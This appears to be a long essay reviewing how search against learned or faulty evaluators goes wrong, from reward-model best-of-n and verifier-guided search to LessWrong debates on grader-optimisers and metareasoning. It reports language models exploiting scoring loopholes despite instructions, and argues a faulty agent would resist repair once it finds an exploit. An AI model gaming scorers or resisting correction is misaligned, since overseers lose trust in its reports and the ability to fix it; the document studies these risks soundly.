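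Gui and colleagues also measured how common the decline is when S is whether an answer is correct. In 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers to each question, the decline was rare and occurred only in code generation. On two sets of mathematics problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

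The exception came when the researchers removed the question and scored the answer alone. On the harder problems, one reward model then did best when choosing among 4 answers instead of 64, and by 256 answers the share of correct choices had fallen by 6 percentage points. The clear decline disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. An unfamiliar input format is a plausible cause, which would make this another case of a network failing on inputs unlike its training data.

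These results are compatible with the 2022 curve, since most of the pools were far too small to reach the declines seen there. Plain best-of-n has no step that could have rejected the bad choices. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a way to estimate from the scores alone when drawing more answers becomes risky, but the method is designed for reward models whose scores already separate right answers from wrong ones.

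### Tree search guided by a verifier

Tree search builds a mathematical solution step by step. A *verifier*, a network trained to judge whether a solution is on the right track, scores the partial solutions, and the search extends the best and drops the rest. Repeated sampling, a simpler alternative, generates n complete solutions independently.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared verifier-guided tree search with repeated sampling on school and competition math problems, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. With few samples, tree search did better because it concentrated on promising paths. Its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. This happened both with verifiers that score individual steps and with verifiers that predict the final outcome. Yu and colleagues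 found that the verifiers misranked partial solutions, so the search sometimes dropped every path that led to a right answer. This was worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data.

An invented example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose that a language model solves a certain kind of problem 5 per cent of the time. Sixteen independent attempts then include a right answer 56 per cent of the time, and 64 attempts include one 96 per cent of the time. Suppose that tree search reaches 80 per cent with the computation of 16 attempts, but that on one problem in ten the verifier always scores the only valid first step too low to keep. Then tree search can never get above 90 per cent, whatever its budget. (Repeated sampling still has to pick out its right answer. If the same verifier does the picking, the best-of-n problem returns.)

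S was whether the final answer was correct, H was the verifier's score, and R was the same score applied at every step. Applying the score at every step limits what a later rejection could achieve. After best-of-n selection, a perfect checker could reject the top-scoring answer and try the next one, but after a tree search that has dropped every valid path, it could only report failure.

Bakshi and Bose found something similar when a verifier chose each of a robot's actions from several random variations. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 variations gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, while a single random variation gave 755. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing was better at every number of variations they tried.

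### Where more search kept helping

Search against a learned model often works well. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and six lost at most 8 per cent of the problems they had solved, including two that lost none. In the arm experiments, harder search improved window opening with every number of labels, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. The window differed from the drawer in that random changes to the plan did much less harm and that the evaluator more than made up for this harm by choosing well among the changes. Data coverage doesn't explain the improvement, because most of the states that the arm reached were outside the labelled data even without search.

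Predicting only a short way ahead and replanning often also seem to protect a planner. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only a small gap between predicted and actual returns when a simulated two-link pendulum had to swing itself upright, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Replanning also helped Tian and colleagues' agent. In the released set-up for the door task, each search stops after 10 rounds and the agent can replan from wherever it ends up. With this set-up, the plain planner solved 88 per cent of the problems by its second plan.

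A search can overestimate its returns without having exploited the model, because an error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan the search chooses. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with samplers and found that all of them overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount. It attributes this to learned values that were too high to begin with.

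"More search" can mean looking further ahead as well as comparing more plans. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot that planned entirely from its own predictions succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it looked 5 steps ahead and in 36 per cent when it looked 30 steps ahead. Looking 30 steps ahead took six times as much computation, but it let the planner compare the goal with a predicted state closer to the end of the task. When the robot could also observe the real result after each action, success rose to 52 per cent.

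Better training data can make a harmful search useful, and the source of the data matters. With 2,000 artificial labels instead of 500, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but it still cut the return on a plate-sliding task from 977 to 319. Bakshi and Bose then went back to 500 labels for the drawer, but used half of them on clips of the planner's own behaviour. This raised the return under the hardest search from 504 to 834.

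## Asking the agent to judge its own search

In these experiments, settings fixed how long the planners searched. Chantiel wondered whether an agent could decide this for itself. The agent would periodically pause its search and use its utility function to evaluate the likely result of continuing. If that result was bad, perhaps because the search might settle on a hardware fault, the agent would direct the search elsewhere.

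Suppose the bus planner pauses after every 100 timetables to decide whether to keep searching. If it hasn't scored W yet, it can compare stopping with continuing in general terms, and H will handle both descriptions correctly. But if W was among the last 100 timetables, the planner already holds a plan that scores 999,999,999, and stopping now means sending the buses to the airport road. The check decides only whether to search further, so it has to come before the search finds W.

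### The race between repair and discovery

Before its search reaches W, a faulty agent that thinks about its faults in general terms wants to repair them, as Nesov argued. Once it has found W, it has a far stronger reason to leave them alone, even if it sees only one chance in a thousand of getting every bus into position. Pursuing W still has an expected score of about a million, while the repair scores 0.90. The agent will therefore resist anyone who tries to repair it.

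Nesov expected the AI to repair its faults before they did serious harm. A natural fault will most likely crash the system or break something unimportant, and even a broken AI has a motive to fix its own thinking, so it should get plenty of chances to do so. It could add redundant hardware, or run several versions of its software, built with different low-level choices, and compare their results. It could also test its code and prove mathematically that it is correct. Engineers already know how to do these things but seldom find them worth the trouble. Nesov thought the danger would be serious only if the AI wanted to exploit its own faults, whereas it wants to fix them.

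Chantiel agreed that such measures would help. But the agent would have to think of the problem and finish the repair before its search found W, and a more capable agent would do both faster.

A simple model shows why speed alone doesn't help. Suppose that the search finds W at an average rate of d times an hour, that the agent completes a repair at an average rate of r times an hour, and that both happen at random moments. The chance that W comes first is then

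d / (d + r).

If a search scores a million plans a second and one in a billion is faulty, it finds a faulty plan about every 17 minutes. If the repair takes a day on average, W comes before the repair 99 per cent of the time. An agent that searches and repairs ten times faster has the same odds.

Chantiel pointed out that a person would think "my AI might have hardware faults" long before finding any particular faulty world. An AI, by contrast, might be very quick at small technical problems, such as finding an input that makes a function return 999,999,999, but slower to realise that the function needs repair. The evolutionary algorithms that exploited flawed simulators are an extreme case, since they found the flaws but could not represent the idea of a flaw. A language model trained on articles about rowhammer has a much smaller gap between the two abilities.

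The model also assumes that the agent keeps searching at full speed while it works on the repair, but the agent doesn't have to. Planning a repair probably takes far less searching. If 10,000 candidates are enough, the chance of meeting a one-in-a-billion fault along the way is about one in 100,000. Designers can build the agent to repair itself before it runs its large searches, so that it is very unlikely to meet the fault before fixing it. Chantiel guessed that things would probably work out.

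### The question the planner never asks

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, criticised planners of this kind in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. The essay considers agents that maximise the output of a "grader" of plans, and agents that apply a fixed utility function to all possible plans and take the best. Turner thinks both designs are doomed, because they give the agent a reason to find inputs that fool the evaluation, and people are unlikely to build an evaluation that can't be fooled.

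One reply, apparently by Charles Foster, imagines interrupting such an agent in the middle of a thought and printing its *stack trace*, the list of which part of a program has called which. In outline, it would look like this:

```
main
    deliberate
        take the highest-scoring of all plans
            apply the grader to one plan
                predict what that plan would lead to
```

The agent considers what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, but not what would happen if it used a particular method to generate plans. If it considered the method too, it would foresee that scoring every possible plan and choosing the highest-scoring one would produce a plan that fools the grader. It would then drop that method because it serves the agent's interests badly.

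This is the difference between scoring a plan and judging the search. The stack trace also shows where the agent would have to judge its search. Chantiel worried that an agent might reach the answer "not desirable" without this affecting its search. At the second line, "deliberate", the program commits to taking the highest-scoring plan, so the question about methods has to come there, before the search starts. Further down, the program is already grading one plan, and it is too late to change the method.

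The reply contains no alternative to the rejected method. Another commenter objected that planning may be a very effective ingredient of AI. Unless people can be persuaded to do without planning, somebody will have to work out how to keep its benefits while avoiding the danger.

An agent could search much less. TurnTrout reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions, and relying mostly on habits and quick judgements about what to think about next. If one plan in a million is an exploit, considering three plans carries a three-in-a-million risk of finding one. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that people still fall for scams and join cults even though they think this way. An AI as capable as a whole society might also have to search as much as the society does.

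If eight billion people each considered three plans a day, they would come across about 24,000 exploits daily at that rate, but each exploit would affect only the decision in which it came up. A single search over the same 24 billion plans would almost certainly select an exploit and apply it to everything. The total amount of thinking therefore matters less than how many plans compete for one decision and how much depends on that decision.

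### Thinking as an action with a price

Researchers were studying how a program should decide what to compute long before this debate. They call this *metareasoning*, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of it in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action, worth taking if the expected improvement in the eventual decision outweighs the time the computation takes. They also used this idea to control the search of a program that plays the board game Othello.

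Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, put the problem in a form that suits the bus planner. A program has to choose among several options whose utilities it doesn't know. At each step it can either do another computation, at a cost c, or stop. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected utility given all the results so far. Write μᵢ for that expected utility of option i, and N for the number of computations. The program then tries to maximise the expected value of

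(the largest μᵢ when it stops) − cN.

Hay and colleagues proved that if each computation subtracts c from the value of the result, the best possible program does, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by c. If a random timetable is worth 0.5 on average and none is worth more than 1, perfect information is worth at most 0.5. If c is 0.001, the best program therefore does at most 500 computations on average. A cruder program looks only one computation ahead and stops if it expects that computation to improve the result by less than c. It never continues when the best program would stop, but it often stops too early, because it can take several computations to change a decision.

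Even a very rough rule for how long to think can be useful. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) simulated 100,000 decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, agents could draw random samples from a model of the world, with a deduction from their payoff for each sample. Agents that always drew the same number of samples averaged 67.4 at best. An agent that drew more samples when the deduction was small and fewer when it was large averaged 68.5, even with one extra deduction for working out how many to draw.

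In all of this work, the only reason to stop computing is the penalty c. If c were zero, a program could compute forever without its choice ever getting worse. The faulty planner has a different reason to stop, because further search can make its choice worse even when c is zero.

### Why more computation is supposed to be harmless

There is a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Icard traces it to work by I. J. Good in 1967, and its proof takes one line. An agent that acts now picks the option with the highest current estimate, E(Uᵢ). An agent that first does a computation will see some result o, with probability P(o), and then pick the option with the highest revised estimate, E(Uᵢ | o). On average it expects

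Σ P(o) × maxᵢ E(Uᵢ | o) ≥ maxᵢ Σ P(o) × E(Uᵢ | o) = maxᵢ E(Uᵢ).

The inequality holds because choosing separately for each result can't be worse than picking the same option whatever the result. The equality holds only if the agent's present estimate of each option is the average of the estimates it expects to have later. Icard states this condition explicitly, and it is a version of what philosophers call *reflection*. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote that an agent who violates it expects the computation to be "brainwashing, delusional, or otherwise epistemologically pathological".

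That fairly describes running H on W. Suppose some exploits are much worse than a traffic jam, perhaps because the buses also block every ambulance, and the designers value such a world at −100. The planner can choose plan A, which is certainly worth 0.6, or plan B, which has a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit and is otherwise equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8.

An agent that acts at once takes A and gets 0.6. An agent with a sound utility function can score B first and take it only if it is worth 0.8, which brings the average up to 0.699. The faulty planner also scores B first, but takes it whenever it is an exploit as well. Its average is

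(0.495 × 0.6) + (0.495 × 0.8) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.307.

The faulty planner would have done far better without seeing the score of 999,999,999. But the score is very informative, because no legitimate plan scores anywhere near that high. An agent that knew this could infer that B was an exploit, choose A, and also average 0.699. The theorem applies to that agent because it learns from the score. The faulty planner instead adopts the score as its new estimate, a step the proof doesn't allow for.

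Philosophers have studied the same step as a question about whom to trust. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of your own. They describe an anti-expert who gives 80 per cent credence to whichever of two possibilities is false. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would do better to place their own bet than to let the anti-expert place it, because they know the anti-expert will always choose the false one. H resembles the anti-expert when it judges exploits, because it ranks them highest when they should rank lowest.

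Trust can also be limited to certain questions. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. The planner could trust H about ordinary timetables in the same way. Dorst and colleagues also point out that nobody can satisfy the usual reflection principle towards an adviser who may be less than certain of being worth trusting. An agent that suspects its own hardware is such an adviser to itself. Their weaker condition lets the agent trust this kind of adviser, provided it still expects following the advice to improve its decisions.

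### Working out when to stop

Suppose now that the planner knows about its fault. Honest plans are equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and H scores them correctly. One plan in a million is an exploit that scores 999,999,999 and is worth −100. The best of n honest plans is worth n/(n + 1) on average, and a search that draws any exploit selects it. With p as the fraction of exploits, a search of n plans therefore has an expected value of

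(1 − p)ⁿ × n/(n + 1) − 100 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

| Plans compared | Chance of drawing an exploit | Expected value of the chosen plan | Expected score of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.91 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 0 | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 10% | −8.6 | 95 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −63 | 632 million |

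The expected value peaks near 100 plans. One more plan improves the best honest one by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) on average. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing a plan worth nearly 1 with one worth −100, an expected loss of about 0.0001. The two are equal when n is about 99. More generally, if an exploit is worth −L, the best number of plans is roughly

1/√(p(L + 1)).

The danger has the same effect as a penalty of 0.0001 for each plan scored. The planner can add this to the penalty for computation and then use Russell and Wefald's theory to decide when to stop.

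Checking during the search, as Chantiel suggested, does slightly better than fixing the number of plans in advance. If the best plan so far is worth v, the next one improves on it by (1 − v)²/2 on average. This gain falls below the expected loss once v passes about 0.986, so the planner should stop at the first plan worth more than that. This takes about 70 plans on average and gives an expected value of 0.986 instead of 0.98.

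The planner doesn't need to know p accurately. If it thinks exploits are a thousand times rarer than they are, it compares about 3,150 plans and expects 0.68. If it thinks they are a thousand times more common, it stops after two plans and expects 0.67. Both mistakes worsen the result, but neither is disastrous, because the best number of plans depends only on the square root of p. But a planner that believes it has no faults will keep searching until the expected gain no longer justifies the computation.

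The last column of the table shows a more serious failure, in which the planner predicts the possible results of its search in full detail and averages H over them. Each exploit then counts as 999,999,999 instead of −100, and the average rises with every extra plan. So the planner judges its own search and concludes that it should search forever. The judgement helps only if the planner describes an exploit as an exploit when it evaluates the search, without running H on the world itself.

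H's reliability also depends on where a plan came from. A random plan that scores at least 0.9 is worth about 0.95 on average, so the planner can rely on H if someone hands it a single timetable. The highest-scoring of a million plans also almost always scores at least 0.9, but it is worth −63 on average. An agent that considers only how good a plan looks will miss this difference.

### The regress and where it stops

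The agent uses H to judge its search, so any check can trigger the fault, and so can a check on the check. Chantiel ran into the same regress when looking for a safer objective.

Philosophers and economists have described a similar regress in deciding whether to think a problem through. The statistician Leonard Savage asked what a person should do when offered a bet on a remote digit of π. Decision theory recommends betting on the correct digit, but the prize may not be worth the effort of working it out. Deciding whether to work it out also takes effort, and Savage suspected that any formal treatment of the problem would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

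Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the levels with saving for retirement. Someone has to decide how much to save, how to make that decision, and how to choose among ways of making it. Some theorists have proved that such a hierarchy eventually converges, though typically only after uncountably many levels. Thorstad doubts that any real decision-maker's situation resembles this.

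Icard discusses a more practical answer to Savage from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who said that a programmer who spends ten minutes with a pencil deciding how to run a calculation that takes hours can ignore the ten minutes. Icard replies that we would still like to know when the higher levels take little enough effort to ignore. He also argues that nobody can consult decision theory before every choice, because consulting it is a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends not deliberating.

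The same approach works for faults, except that the planner adds up risks instead of costs. Suppose one description in a million triggers a fault at every level. If the planner chooses its search size from the seven in the table, the chance that one of those seven evaluations goes wrong is about seven in a million. Even if every such error made it choose the largest search, which would lower the expected value by about 64, the expected loss would be less than 0.0005. Another level with seven options would add about the same amount. The agent can therefore stop after one or two levels with very little risk. Icard's sampling agent did something similar, since its rule had only five possible answers.

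If each level of the regress is a large search, each extra layer of checking makes the agent less safe. An agent that searches a million possible objectives for its planner has a 63 per cent chance of settling on a faulty one. With three such levels, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 95 per cent. A short list doesn't help if the agent picked its entries from a million candidates, because any of those could have triggered the fault. Somebody has to write the list without running H on a huge number of candidates, and the designers could do this.

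A short list also protects only against rare faults. If H misjudges searches in general, or the agent is badly wrong about how common exploits are, the agent will choose the wrong entry even from a short list. This is a greater worry for learned evaluators than for rowhammer, because a network may never have been trained on examples about the agent's own planning.

The evaluator could also refuse to look at some plans. TurnTrout imagined a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years evaluating a single plan, and argued that some plan would impair their judgement and get a huge score. Wei Dai suggested that the group spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving themselves, then return an error if looking at the plan still didn't seem safe. TurnTrout answered that any evaluation short of a perfectly robust one would be hacked. That conclusion is too hasty, at least for the bus planner,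 because a refusal that needs only a short, general description of the plan doesn't expose H to the data that triggers the fault. But the evaluator still has to decide which plans to refuse without examining them closely, and Wei Dai's suggestion doesn't include a way to do this.

Russell's own answer was to take the question away from the agent. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them, which he calls *bounded optimal*, must do best in the environments it is meant for. The definition needs no hierarchy of levels. It also seems to take faults into account, if "best" means best by the designers' standards on the real machine. A bounded optimal planner with the fault in the table would behave as though it knew to stop early. But there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ ways to fill a single kilobyte,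 so designers who look for the best program with a large automated search will have the same problem as the planner.

Even the best stopping rule sometimes returns an exploit, about once in 10,000 runs for a search of 100 plans. Thorstad discusses a similar case, in which someone books the first hotel room that meets a few simple requirements. This sensibly saves effort, but the guest may reject an excellent cheap room for being a mile too far away and end up with a barely adequate one. On reflection, the guest would probably change the booking. Thorstad prefers to assess the method and the booking separately, whereas many theorists say that the booking is rational because the method was. Separate assessment seems right for the planner as well. An agent can, without contradiction, approve of its search and reject the plan it returned, so even if the agent would reject W, that doesn't by itself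 show that it planned badly.

### Language models that exploit a scorer despite instructions

Language models offer the closest real test of whether a judgement about a method affects behaviour, because the same network can both act on a task and answer questions about it. The models METR tested exploited the scoring in nearly every attempt at one task, with no obvious difficulty finding the loophole. It is less clear whether knowing that an exploit is unwelcome leads a model to avoid it.

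*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested this on five models from 2024 and 2025, using adapted versions of METR's task, a chess task from the research group Palisade, and two scenarios about shutting a model down. OpenAI's o3 exploited the tasks by far the most, often even when its instructions told it not to, followed by o1-preview. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged which runs counted, including its own, using a single prompt, so it may have misclassified some. Today's models are also much stronger, although the 2026 study of self-improving code agents found that newer models still raise a measured score without doing the real task better.

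The instruction informed o3 that the user didn't want the exploit, which Chantiel's agent would have to work out for itself, but this often didn't stop o3 from using it. Similarly, a low value of H on "I am acting on a fault" has no effect on the search by the planner in the stack trace. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model chooses its actions from input that includes the instruction, so the instruction can at least influence them.

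If such a model were asked afterwards whether it had done what the user wanted, and it answered no, that would be good evidence that it could recognise an exploit. It would be weak evidence that the model valued anything else, because a model can describe a user's wishes accurately without caring about them.

Developers also typically train models to give answers that people approve of, while training on programming tasks often rewards passing automatic tests. A model could learn to condemn exploits in conversation and use them on programming tasks, without either habit affecting the other. Inferring a model's values from its exploits is just as risky. Exploiting a scorer doesn't prove that a model values high scores for their own sake, because it may have misread the task or taken the score to be the real objective.

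A model's actions are better evidence when its answer could still change its plan. Before the model starts, an experimenter could ask it which methods the user would reject and give it an honest way to report that the task is too hard. The experimenter could then count how often the model still uses a method it said the user would reject.

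## Whether agents aim their search at their own evaluations

A model that can tell which methods its user would reject still needs a reason to avoid them. Alex Turner's essay about agents that exploit adversarial inputs was the first of three essays from 2022 about where that reason could come from. Turner claims that an agent will keep its search away from plans that would fool it if it cares about the results of its plans, but will look for such plans if it cares about how its plans score. Several readers doubted that these are two different kinds of agent. Part of the disagreement is about which kind training tends to produce, and experiments can now test that.

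### Two ways to make a child work hard

Turner imagines a mother whose child keeps getting into trouble at school. She can give the child one of two motives. *Value-child* cares about working hard, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever the mother would evaluate as working hard. A clever evaluation-child will exploit flaws in her judgement to find plans that impress her more than hard work does. She can rely on this child only if she would correctly judge every plan the child could think of.

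Evaluation-child is a *grader-optimiser*, Turner's term for an agent whose main aim is a high output from an evaluation procedure. In some proposals for safe AI, an actor proposes plans, a grader estimates how many diamonds, for example, each plan would produce, and the designers train the actor to want high grades. Turner thinks the designers get the wrong agent even if this training succeeds, because the actor values diamonds only as a way to get grades. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

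Grader-optimisation doesn't require tampering with a physical grader. An actor could aim for the grade that Albert Einstein would have given its plan, even though Einstein is dead and can't be tampered with. Designers can also grade an agent during training without making it a grader-optimiser. Rewards strengthen whatever habits of thought led to them, and Turner thinks those habits needn't involve any thought of reward.

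People who rate their options aren't grader-optimisers either. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants a fun day. They would be a grader-optimiser if their only goal were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

In Turner's story about value-child's first day with its new motive, some friends start talking about a video game. Value-child predicts that the conversation will make it daydream about the game during maths, so it asks about a homework problem and starts to walk away. It makes predictions and judges some futures better than others, but it never searches for the plan that it would rate highest.

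Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Valuing candy might consist of a few thousand habits, such as planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of these habits would still value candy. Turner concludes that values steer a search and are not its target, so they don't have to give the right answer for every conceivable input.

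A reflective agent also uses its values to decide what to think about next. Turner gives the example of an agent that wants diamonds and could be fooled by a certain plan. If the agent evaluated the plan, the result would be the largest number that the computer can store. But if it evaluated the act of thinking the plan through in detail, the result would be −1, because it predicts that it would fall for the plan and make no diamonds. The agent decides whether to think the plan through before it evaluates the plan itself, so it avoids doing so.

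All of this requires the agent to recognise a dangerous plan from an outline, which it won't always do. One reader suggested that value-child might pick up some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make it more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that value-child would not be looking for such mistakes. That is an advantage if the mistakes are rare, but if they are common, an agent will make them without looking for them.

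Turner also considered the objection that an agent that gets smarter will probably consider more options, which seems to bring back the optimiser's curse. Turner answered that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that deludes it, and will avoid doing so if it can foresee the result. But a planner whose memory chips have an unknown fault may well fail to foresee the result.

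### Five changes at a time

An appendix to the third essay contains a preliminary program for such an agent. In outline (the names here differ from the original), it works like this:

```
plan = do nothing
best = diamonds(world(plan))
repeat:
    ask the world model for five changes to the plan
    for each change:
        new = the plan with this change
        if diamonds(world(new)) > best:
            plan = new
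            best = diamonds(world(new))
            go back and ask for five more changes
    carry out the plan
    stop if finished
```

Suppose that doing nothing yields 0 diamonds. The program might first consider waiting a day, which also yields 0, and then renting a diamond press, which yields 40. It accepts the press without looking at the other three suggestions and asks for five changes to the new plan. When none of the five is an improvement, it acts. (As printed, the code predicts the consequences of the old plan where it should use the changed one, so it would never find an improvement. The comments in the code make the intention clear.)

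This program considers at most 200 plans (forty rounds of five suggestions), far fewer than Chantiel's loop. If one suggestion in a million leads to an exploit state, the chance that any of the 200 does is about 0.02 per cent. But if the world model produces such a plan, the program accepts it and carries it out, as Chantiel's loop would.

The program's protection therefore depends on which changes the world model generates, and how many. Turner allows for plans that include running a different kind of search. The program would evaluate the consequences of such a plan before carrying it out, and could then reject a wide search, but it doesn't evaluate its own outer loop this way.

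### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this looked like an ordinary planner and that Turner ought to call it a grader-optimiser, because the suggestions and the loop seemed to serve only to find plans with a high output from the diamond evaluation. Shah asked for a definition of grader-optimiser that excluded Turner's program but included agents that choose whatever action an overseer would approve of most, since Turner wanted designers to give up on those. The definition also had to explain why those agents would probably end in disaster, in a way that didn't apply equally to Turner's program.

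Turner compared the program to the standard method for training neural networks, which reduces the network's error at each step but doesn't pick a network at random from those with the lowest possible error. Accepting local improvements likewise differs from seeking the highest possible grade. The comparison is right about how far the search goes, but it doesn't explain why the program has a different aim, and Turner admitted to having no satisfactory definition.

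A clearer contrast came from changing what the program evaluates in each predicted world. Turner's program evaluates a plan by how many diamonds there will be, while a grader-optimiser evaluates it by what number the diamond grader will output. If a plan would make the grader's arithmetic overflow and return infinity, Turner's program rejects it because it makes no diamonds, but the grader-optimiser may well carry it out.

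Shah accepted this example but thought it showed only the danger of a bad grader. He thought a better grader would also consider how each plan might affect the grader itself, and would mark down any plan to trick or replace it. Both designs depend on some part of the agent, either the grader or the world model, noticing the trick, and Shah saw no reason to expect the grader to be much worse at this. Turner's question doesn't rule out the exploit state W either, because the agent's present evaluation of that predicted world is itself wrong.

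Turner next replied that an agent's past affects which plans it thinks of. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist grade plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because their past concerns have taught them different things. An agent that earned rewards by raising a grader's output will have learned tricks for doing so and might propose studying how the grader works, which an agent that earned rewards by making diamonds would rarely think to do. This argument is good for exploits that take deliberate study but weaker for plans that trigger a fault by accident.

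Shah answered that if safety depends on what an agent learned in training, then the case for one design has to include an account of that training, which was missing from the argument about motives. Shah saw no reason given there for why the mother would get value-child. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

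Shah also questioned what it means for an agent to avoid errors in its own values. Suppose that an AI that values diamonds finds a way to save energy by allowing some impurities, and that its factories are so large that even a saving of 0.001 per cent matters. It has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond, and it may have to protect its concept of a diamond from its own ideas for saving energy. If it settles on a loose definition, its designers might call that an error, but they would be judging it by their own standard. Shah thought that without such an outside standard, it made no sense to speak of errors in the values of an agent that never questions them.

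Another commenter argued that grader-optimisation must be harder because it adds a second gap. Under either design, the agent's motive may differ from what the designers wanted, and a grader-optimiser also cares about evaluations instead of the thing evaluated. Shah replied that whether it is harder depends on the sizes of the gaps. Optimising a person's evaluations also has the advantage that nobody has to specify the right values in advance.

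Near the end of the exchange, Turner summarised how difficult each of them seemed to think the two approaches were:

| Task | Approach | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motive | Grader-optimisation | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Giving the agent the intended motive | Direct values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motive | Grader-optimisation | Extremely hard | Very hard |
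| Getting good results once it has that motive | Direct values | Hard | Hard |

Turner suggested to Shah that they now agreed that the program was not a grader-optimiser and that approval-seeking agents were. Shah did not agree, and still had no coherent concept that separated the program from approval-seeking agents in this way. Shah also remained unsure which approach would fail more gently if the grader or the values were somewhat wrong. Turner thought that a grader, unlike values, had to withstand an actor's efforts to fool it.

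### The conflict that moves off-stage

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that must evaluate an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns could lose a few of those patterns and still work, much as someone can lose a habit and still value candy.

Byrnes's more serious objection was that an agent that values diamonds directly may still conflict with a programmer who wants diamonds. A grader-optimiser pursues diamonds as the grader understands them, and it may exploit any difference between that understanding and the programmer's. An agent that values diamonds directly pursues them as it understands them, which may also differ from what the programmer meant. The agent might then think of a plan that it considers a good idea and the programmer considers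 a loophole. Byrnes wrote that this conflict is "off-stage" because this way of describing the agent leaves the programmer out.

A later comment, apparently also by Byrnes, distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that an agent lists plans and grades them. The second is that the agent's world model includes its own grader, and that its best plans are those for getting a high grade from that grader. Turner found nothing in the comment to disagree with.

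Chantiel's bus planner searches exhaustively but never thinks about H, so it fits only the first description. Turner criticised both exhaustive search and grader-optimisation. The two criticisms need to stay separate because an agent can care about the right thing and still search too widely for its evaluation to be reliable.

Another commenter expected capable agents to outgrow the kind of values Turner described. Suppose a pandemic closes the school and value-child moves to a tropical island, where its old habits don't fit the new distractions. If it adapts well, it may have done so by noticing what those habits were for, making "working hard" an explicit goal and planning for it. An agent that does this has given its planner something to maximise, and may have misinterpreted its own habits.

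### Diamonds and Liemonds

The same dispute came up in a LessWrong question about whether the safety properties of powerful AI have to be *adversarially robust*, meaning they hold even against inputs chosen to break them. The person who asked couldn't see where the adversary would come from, since designers have already made a serious mistake if their system is trying to break its own safety properties.

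One commenter, here called the critic, answered that the adversary is the agent's own planner. Suppose an agent has three trained networks. One suggests actions, one predicts their results, and a value network rates those results. The agent uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many sequences of actions in the predicted world and favours those with high ratings. If the value network gives some strange situation an abnormally high rating, the search will tend to find it, even without any intent to do harm.

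Another commenter, here called the defender because they took Turner's side, objected that a planner is a tool the rest of the agent uses to turn a goal into a plan. An agent that wants diamonds calls the planner with "get diamonds". If it called the planner with "maximise my value function", it would get plans for exploiting its own evaluation, but it has no reason to do that. People also give their planning a specific goal, such as getting to a bar or getting promoted.

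On the defender's view, the search objective R is a description of diamonds, not H. This is a real difference in design, but the planner still has to calculate how well each plan fits the description, and that calculation can have its own faults.

The critic illustrates the problem with *Liemonds*, invented fakes that the agent's value function counts as diamonds. They take far fewer resources to make, so the agent can make more of them and get a far higher total score. The critic then imagines a reflective agent choosing what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences, some possibly hostile, or study how to make either diamonds or Liemonds. The agent rejects the simulations because they might hack it. It then picks Liemonds over diamonds because they score higher, and it is perfectly happy with the result.

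The defender replied that an agent trained on real diamonds would have no particular reason to think of Liemonds. It would read about diamonds, ask jewellers for them and learn how to manufacture them, all of which lead to diamonds. Making Liemonds takes different steps, which nobody rewarded. The defender also expected the agent to keep learning after release, so each real diamond would improve its idea of what it was looking for.

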